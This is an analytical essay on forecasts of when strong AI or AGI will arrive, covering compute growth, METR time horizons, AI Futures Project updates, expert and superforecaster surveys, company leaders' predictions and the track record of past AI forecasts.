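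Eli Lifland, a forecaster at AI Futures Project, guesses that data shortages would lengthen timelines a bit, at least if developers can't fully rely on synthetic data (training material that AI systems generate).

Funding for further growth depends mostly on whether revenue keeps up. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about 10x a year, made up more of the total. AI Futures Project doesn't expect that pace to last and uses 5–7x for Anthropic's current growth. Even so, a $200 billion cluster looks more plausible than it did in 2025, since Anthropic alone now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing.

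Epoch AI judged in 2025 that exponential growth would probably continue to 2030 on every key trend. It named a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. It named one cause of faster progress, the automation of AI research.

### If computing power grows more slowly

A slowdown in the growth of physical compute would delay strong AI but not necessarily prevent it, because algorithms would keep improving. If physical compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year and increases a thousandfold in about 2.8 years. If physical compute grew only 1.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency still grew 3x, the same increase would take about 4.6 years.

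Algorithms might not keep improving at their current pace, though, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use chips. If efficiency gains fell to 1.7x a year, the thousandfold increase would take more than seven years. Nobody has measured how strongly algorithmic progress depends on compute, because both have grown together throughout the deep learning era.

Forecasters who expect a slowdown therefore get lopsided distributions of arrival dates. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explained that it projects slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers in later years. If strong AI doesn't arrive during the present build-up, each later year adds less probability, so the remainder is spread over decades.

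### How METR measures a time horizon

Compute measures what goes into a model. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures what comes out. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

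chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon does not measure how long the model takes.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points has a b of about 0.58 and a 90% horizon of about seven minutes. An employer who needs work done correctly nine times in ten would therefore find the model much less capable than the 50% figure suggests.

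METR's estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from 89 days, for models since 2024, to about seven months, for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. The difference comes partly from the choice of starting point. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The doubling time up to Opus 4.6 is 4.7 months measured from GPT-4 and 3.4 months measured from o1.

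Noise in the latest measurement accounts for more of the dispute. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 would be 4.8 months if the true value were 5 hours and 2.1 months if it were 66. To measure a model accurately, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

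METR could add longer tasks, but a task that takes a person several weeks is expensive to time and hard to score. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### From a horizon to a date

A forecast based on the trend has to specify what horizon would count as the arrival of strong AI. Forecasters usually choose one or more work-years of 2,000 hours each. In May 2026 the longest 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would take a 645-fold increase, or 9.3 doublings.

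| Doubling time | One work-year | Three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| 4 months | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| 7 months | October 2031 | September 2032 |

With a four-month doubling time, tripling the threshold adds only about six months, so the doubling time matters far more than the exact threshold. But the table assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that a horizon of about a work-year on tasks like METR's is enough.

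AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses the horizon to forecast when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo lowered the threshold for this milestone from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland estimated every 4.5. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

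Kokotajlo's median is a year earlier than the table's entry for a four-month doubling time. Starting from the May figure, a constant doubling time cannot produce that median, but a shrinking one can. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 9.3 doublings take 25 months and end in June 2028. Under the same assumption, an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months, so the horizon would pass any threshold by September 2029.

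Nobody has a firm basis for choosing between a constant and a shrinking doubling time. AI Futures Project counts this among the "huge weaknesses" of the method, along with uncertainty about which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an automated coder. In August 2026 it therefore added two other ways to forecast the date of an automated coder. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that the project's forecasters associate with an automated coder. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

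The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20x. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. But the starting value is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04–1.2x, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.1x, the same calculation gives late 2029.

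Kokotajlo's doubling time also relies on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey was little evidence of overall risk, citing its small sample, its framing and how hard it is for people to give calibrated answers to such questions. AI Futures Project replies, in effect, that a constant bias would not hide a rising trend. That is fair, but the bias may have grown if employees' enthusiasm rose along with uplift.

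All three routes gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured answers they already believed. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the combined model was overconfident. He lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

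### Do benchmark horizons carry over to real work?

OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their AI systems succeed at tasks set by their own researchers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates from these data that the systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, after he adjusts the figures upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's benchmark gives task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

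Part of the gap is expected. METR bases its human completion times on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Real tasks are also less tidy than METR's. They depend on colleagues and other unfinished work, their goals change, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

A gap of fixed size would only delay the forecast. A horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would need 12.9 doublings to reach a work-year, which would take until early 2031 at four months per doubling and until 2034 at seven. Naam makes the more damaging claim that the gap is widening. He points out that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, the four-month doubling time doesn't apply to real work. Four months of data from one company can't establish that, especially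 as OpenAI changed its method between its two releases.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a different estimate. Its author thinks the 50% horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies is only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and sees no sign that the difference is growing quickly. On software tasks that a computer can easily check, he thinks the horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, rather than the four times he had expected. Both analysts find that AI does best where success is easy to verify. Developers can train a model on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, but they have no equally easy way to tell whether a research plan was wise.

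### The case that current methods fall short

In a 2025 survey of AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about scaling, and developers have since relied more on other techniques, such as training models by trial and error on checkable problems and letting them work longer on each answer. So the respondents could be right about scaling alone, and strong AI could still arrive soon.

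Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. He argues that a mind needs an internal model of the world to predict the effects of its actions, and that learning to predict text does not produce one. He expects a system that learned mainly from language to lack a young child's understanding of physical things, and therefore to plan badly. GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the claim about planning, but weaker evidence against the claim about physical understanding because the games are so simple.

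Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable because they do well on cases like those they trained on but fail unpredictably on others, and that a dependable system would also need explicit symbols and rules. Recent results in mathematics are the hardest for him to explain, because a long proof fails if one step is wrong. In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the result stands, a system built on a neural network helped solve a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since 1859.

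Marcus can reply that Lean supplies the kind of symbolic rules he asked for. The reply has some force, but it makes his position a weaker reason to doubt that strong AI will be built, because developers can attach such tools to existing models. It also leaves open how reliable the models are where no checker exists.

According to Tom's Guide, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in April 2026 that models don't learn continuously from experience, lose track of important information over long tasks and still make basic errors of logic. Engineers have partly worked around the memory problem, as with the adapter that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. But storing notes is different from learning a job, which changes what a person can do next month. Hassabis evidently expects these gaps to close within a few years, since he now forecasts AGI for 2028 or 2029.

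In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to diffuse slowly, transforming the economy over decades. Organisations have to find uses for a new method, build products around it, rearrange their work and satisfy regulators, and they argue that better models don't speed up any of this. Some adoption in 2026 has been very fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. But programmers can adopt AI unusually easily, because they can install a tool themselves and test what it produces. Slow diffusion would postpone transformative AI, but it would postpone strong AI only if systems have to learn from practice in real workplaces before they can do the work, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is often the case.

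More data may not settle these disputes quickly. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and see the same evidence, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The feedback in Davidson's model makes progress accelerate only if the remaining research problems don't get harder too quickly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas usually become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

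Thorstad's chip example is less discouraging than it first appears. Capacity doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, so each doubling made the next one only about 14% harder. If every doubling in AI capability added more than 14% to the effective research effort, and AI research became harder at the same rate, progress would speed up. The comparison leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, and AI labour can't quickly increase the supply of those.

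Thorstad also argues that fast growth often flattens. In 1960, for example, a well-known model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. He is arguing against the idea that AI will rapidly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he grants for the sake of argument that it may approach human intelligence. Even if he is right that growth would later flatten, a short period of acceleration could be enough to make strong AI arrive sooner.

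The best direct evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI.

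The central measurement is Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores, which rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, a 1.9-fold increase in the rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result depends on how METR estimates the difficulty of the test questions. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that other assumptions gave increases from 1.1-fold, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9-fold. The result also depends on including unreleased models. Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump in early 2026 and otherwise unchanged progress.

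Outsiders can't check the most important step, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, so its index could rise faster without the whole field speeding up. According to Infobae, METR itself also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

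Tests of AI agents working alone show a smaller effect. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% of speed cost an estimated $2,500. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving the record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. At budgets above $3,300, humans achieved more per dollar than any of the models. This is compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, because researchers there still use AI mainly as an assistant. But it suggests that the loop did not yet run without people, though newer models may do better.

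AI Futures Project brought its dates forward again because of METR's findings. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is more than strong AI requires, would exist before 2028.

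In these forecasts, the authors treat METR's 80% guess as roughly right and infer from it that AI is currently speeding up progress by 1.7x. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

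## What do experts expect, and what were they told to assume?

Surveys of AI researchers are the other common basis for a date. Most of the large surveys asked respondents to assume no catastrophe, so the results don't give the overall chance that strong AI will exist by a certain year, though people often quote them as if they did. When Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled conference attendees in 2011, their question began "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes that question and reports a larger survey from 2012–13, which told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

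AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run the largest series of such surveys, and it puts the same words before its question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts) attaches the condition to the estimates from both 2016 and 2022, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) keeps it for the 2023 survey.

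A median of 2047 from such a survey therefore means that HLMI is as likely as not by 2047 if nothing interrupts research. It doesn't show how likely an interruption is, or whether one would come before HLMI. One respondent might put the chance of a ruinous war before 2047 at 2% and another at 60%, and both could still answer "2047".

The condition is also vague. A global nuclear war is clearly a major negative disruption to science, but respondents had to decide whether a long depression or an international ban on large training runs would count. Sandberg and Bostrom's wording is narrower, since it excludes only a global catastrophe that halts progress.

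AI Impacts also sets aside lack of will, at least in part. It tells respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", and its questions about single tasks count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. Its answers are therefore the closest to a dated version of Chalmers's premise. Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, asked when HLMI would exist, which requires someone to have built it.

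Müller and Bostrom also let people answer "never". Seven of the 170 respondents said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, and 28 said that it would never reach 90%. So about one in six had real doubts that HLMI would ever come, even in an undisturbed world. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their medians. This has little effect on the 50% date, but their 90% date, 2075, is the median of only the 142 people who named a year. Only about 42% of all 170 respondents gave HLMI at least a 90% chance of arriving by 2075.

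### The surveys since 1972

| Fielded | Who answered (response rate) | Date of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | Intelligence at adult human level: about 2022 |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference (41%) | Human-level machine intelligence: 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups (31%) | HLMI, defined by most professions: 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 authors from two AI conferences | HLMI, defined by every task: 2061 |
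| 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | HLMI: 2059; full automation of labour: 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals (15%) | HLMI: 2047; full automation: 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 authors from the same six (10%) | HLMI: 2042; full automation: 2098 |

The British AI researcher Donald Michie published the 1972 poll with almost no detail. Müller and Bostrom print his results as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they may be head counts from his 67 respondents. Either way, the median answer was 50 years.

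The last four rows come from AI Impacts. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the newest survey round, which the project ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The medians and the response rate appear in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press. The definition of HLMI is the same as before, and presumably so is the assumption about disruption. The answers were more than 18 months old when the results came out. METR's 50% time horizon for the best models was about 40 minutes when the respondents answered and had reached 12 hours by February 2026.

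AI Impacts collects three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fits a smooth curve through the three points, and averages everybody's curves. The date it publishes is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, rather than a typical researcher's answer. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 100%, 30% and 20%, the average is 50%, although two of the three think it unlikely by then. The averaged curve is also wide, and in the 2023 survey, which people cite for "2047", it gave HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

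The date by which researchers expected an even chance of HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved about 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier in the next survey round. Researchers thought that date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024.

Researchers' forecasts have moved earlier three times in a row. Given how much has happened since December 2024, this is some reason to think 2042 is more likely to be too late than too early. Good forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, because anyone who expects to hold an earlier date next year has reason to hold it now. Still, three moves are too few to prove that researchers react too slowly, and the first was tiny.

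### The same question in other words

AI Impacts asks half its respondents how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve, so they should agree. In 2023 the first group put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057, and the second put it 17 years away, in 2040. The published 50% date, 2047, weights the two groups equally.

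Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate. Asking about fixed years has produced later dates in every round, perhaps because a list that runs to 40 years makes 40 years seem like a sensible distance to consider. The difference between versions is larger than the 13-year shift that made news in the 2023 survey, but it cannot explain that shift because both rounds used both versions. In 2023, even the group that gave later dates estimated 34 years, less than the combined 37 years of 2022.

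The gap is much bigger when the question is about occupations instead of tasks. The dates for full automation of labour and for HLMI were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 in 2024, and more than 60 years apart in both earlier rounds.

Grace and colleagues offer several explanations for the delay, and the first is the most relevant to whether strong AI will precede a catastrophe. The instruction to assume no major disruption comes before the HLMI questions only. People who answered about occupations were free to allow for wars and collapses, which might explain some of the delay but is unlikely to explain all of it. If respondents thought HLMI had, say, an 80% chance of arriving by 2116 in an undisturbed world, they would have to put the chance of a disruption that prevents it at almost 40% to bring the total down to 50%. The survey had no question about that chance, so this can't be checked.

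The order of the questions is a more ordinary explanation. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last, so they had just pictured the hardest case they could think of. People asked about HLMI got no such prompt, although "every task" includes the hardest tasks too. Those asked to name an occupation most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77). AI researchers evidently expected work like their own to be automated last, but AI has since advanced fastest in programming.

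If that explanation is right, the later date could be the more considered one. But respondents may also have been thinking about adoption despite the instruction, or have assumed that occupations involve more physical work than tasks do. Nobody has settled which explanation is right. Most summaries quote only 2047, which is hard to justify when a similar question put to people from the same pool gave 2116.

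These results also show how unsettled the respondents' views were. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and 10% "a lot", even though individual forecasts varied widely. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of low-probability events. They think AI researchers, who are used to numbers, would be less easily swayed.

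### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Through the panel, the institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a survey round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

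This round asked two questions about AGI. The first was how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The second was when this will happen, if it does, and the median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the answers gives the chances without the "if":

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
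|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s, so 2050 is several years too early to quote as the panel's median date. The products are approximate, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

As the institute describes them, neither question includes an instruction to set catastrophe aside. The 20% chance that AGI is not agreed to exist before 2100 should therefore include wars and pandemics that stop the research, as well as bans, technical failure and a panel that cannot agree. This makes LEAP more useful than the older surveys for an unconditional forecast. It still doesn't show whether AGI or catastrophe comes first, since AGI could arrive after a catastrophe but before 2100.

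LEAP's target is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. A majority of the panel must also agree that the system meets these conditions, which could happen well after it does. The superforecasters and experts may have added years to their forecasts for each of these requirements.

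An earlier LEAP question described a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that it had come about. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that the answer is not a probability of rapid progress, because someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid. The LEAP team corrected the description but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. The AGI question is better because it asks for the chance that a majority agrees, though the answer is still a forecast of what people will say.

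The panel's near-term forecasts look slow compared with the measured trend. Experts gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours required about 2.4 doublings. That takes ten months if task length doubles every four months and 17 months if it doubles every seven. The experts' median therefore implied that growth would slow sharply and soon. Superforecasters said 2028, which still implies some slowing. If the panel was too cautious about the next few years, its date for AGI is probably too late as well, though someone could reasonably expect quick progress on software tasks and slow progress on everything else.

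Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were warning about. They also found that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows.

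On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,900 volunteers have estimated when developers will announce the first general AI system. In 2026, their median estimate has ranged from November 2030 to December 2032. The earlier date came with a likely range of March 2028 to October 2036. The later date is listed beside the Metaculus question *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025*, which resolved as "no". A difference of two years within a single year suggests that the crowd does not hold its view firmly.

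The earliest forecasts come from a poll by the cybersecurity news site Cybernews. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints. About 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and only 4% thought it impossible. The median answer thus falls between late 2029 and late 2031.

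Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. That is far easier to meet than LEAP's definition, which probably explains much of the 25-year gap between the two medians. The poll had only 103 respondents, so the 22% would be uncertain by about eight points in either direction even if the sample were random, and there is no sign that it was. Some answers are odd. Almost 6% said that superintelligence, which the poll defined as considerably better than the best human experts in many fields, already exists. And 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% thought it already existed or would within five years, so at least 18% must have held both opinions. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may not have considered the two questions together.

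### What company leaders expect

Leaders of AI companies give earlier dates than nearly all of these groups. Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that some leaders placed AGI one to four years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now says 2028 or 2029, while Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia think AGI is already here. Only a few independent forecasters give dates this early, such as the AI Futures Project, which forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

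These leaders have a financial interest in being believed. A company that expects to build AGI in two years can ask investors for far more money than one that expects it in twenty, and Huang's company sells the chips. That interest doesn't show that they are wrong, however, and their recent forecasts have been fairly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments that leaders expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

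Stretching Hassabis's forecast by the same factor of one to three gives a range from 2028 to the mid-2030s. This range is only a rough guide, because Todd's rule comes from short-term statements made during a period of fast progress, when optimists were bound to score well, and AGI is a vaguer and more distant target than the next model. Todd also has a stake in the comparison, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he judges his own forecasts to have been too slow.

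Anthropic's employees also expect faster AI progress than the American public does, according to *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study the company published. It found that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of staff thought that by then AI could do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers.

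One explanation is that Anthropic's staff know more because they work with the newest models. 59% of them said that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Another is that people who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to join a company that builds it. A third is that staff benefit if the company succeeds. The survey cannot separate these influences. Even if staff do know more, many employees of an AI company write software, where AI helps most, so their experience could be accurate and still be a poor guide to medicine or management.

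### Who answers, and whether they can forecast

The choice of respondents affects the academic surveys too. Of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom, 115 had attended conferences that one or both of them organised. The largest group came from meetings about artificial general intelligence, a subject that mostly attracts people who think it achievable, and had a median of 2040. The 29 respondents from the field's hundred most-cited authors had a median of 2050. The overall median, also 2040, therefore depends a good deal on who received the questionnaire.

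AI Impacts avoids this by writing to everyone with a recent paper at leading conferences and journals, but its sample is skewed the other way. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. If such researchers hold views like those of Anthropic's staff, including more of them would make the forecast date earlier. A different mix of countries would also have changed the result, since in 2023 respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

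Most people who receive these surveys do not answer. Response rates of 10% to 15% are normal for surveys of this size. Grace and colleagues tried to limit the resulting bias by keeping the invitation vague about the subject and offering $50. Their checks found no sign of a large bias, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who never did.

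It is also doubtful that building AI teaches researchers to predict when strong AI will arrive. A researcher who improves image classifiers knows what makes them better, but the arrival of strong AI also depends on chip factories, investors, governments and problems that no one has encountered yet. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and that specialists in other fields have done badly at it. But they argue that researchers still know the technology and the history of its progress better than most people, and that the average of many poor guesses is often good.

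Averaging cancels errors when they are scattered around the truth, but the framing effects show that many of these errors lean in the same direction. If asking about fixed years pushes everybody's date later, then asking ten times as many people measures the same mistake more precisely. The growth of AI Impacts' sample from 352 to 2,778 made the aggregate more stable, but it didn't make respondents better informed about 2047.

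Superforecasters have the general forecasting skill that AI researchers lack, but by Todd's reckoning they misjudged recent progress more than the experts did. In LEAP, their date for AGI was only three years earlier than the experts'. They earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or so, where it is usually right to assume that things will go on much as before. That assumption is risky for a technology whose inputs grow several-fold each year.

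Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this strengthens the evidence because the methods are independent. The agreement is some comfort, but the methods are less independent than that implies, since academics, Metaculus volunteers and modellers all saw the same AI models come out and read one another's forecasts. The shift is better evidence for earlier dates in general than for any particular date. The dates themselves remain untested, because no long-range forecast of AGI has yet been resolved in a way that everyone accepts, and forecasters' records consist almost entirely of nearer and narrower questions.

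## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Some forecasts of strong AI can already be checked because their dates have passed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do", according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. That is nearly the definition of strong AI, and nothing like it existed in 1985.

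Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Two of the four dates that Chalmers collected, Good's and Yudkowsky's, have passed without the predicted machines being built. Vinge and Kurzweil could still be right, since both allowed until 2030.

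People remember these predictions partly because they failed so badly, and they were not typical even then. In Michie's 1972 poll, which Müller and Bostrom reprint, only one or two per cent of the answers put adult-level machine intelligence within ten years, and about seven in ten put it fifty or more years away. By 2006 many people in the field had become very cautious. The organisers of a conference marking fifty years of AI research asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never".

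### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to replace the anecdotes with data. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature from 1950 onward and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year by taking the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a survey. Some cases needed judgement. "Within thirty years", for example, could be read as a range with its midpoint at fifteen years or as a prediction of thirty.

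The predicted dates varied so much that two predictions were often fifty years apart. The most common forecast put AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found this in 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread of time horizons. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI, and that newer predictions might well share the faults of the old ones.

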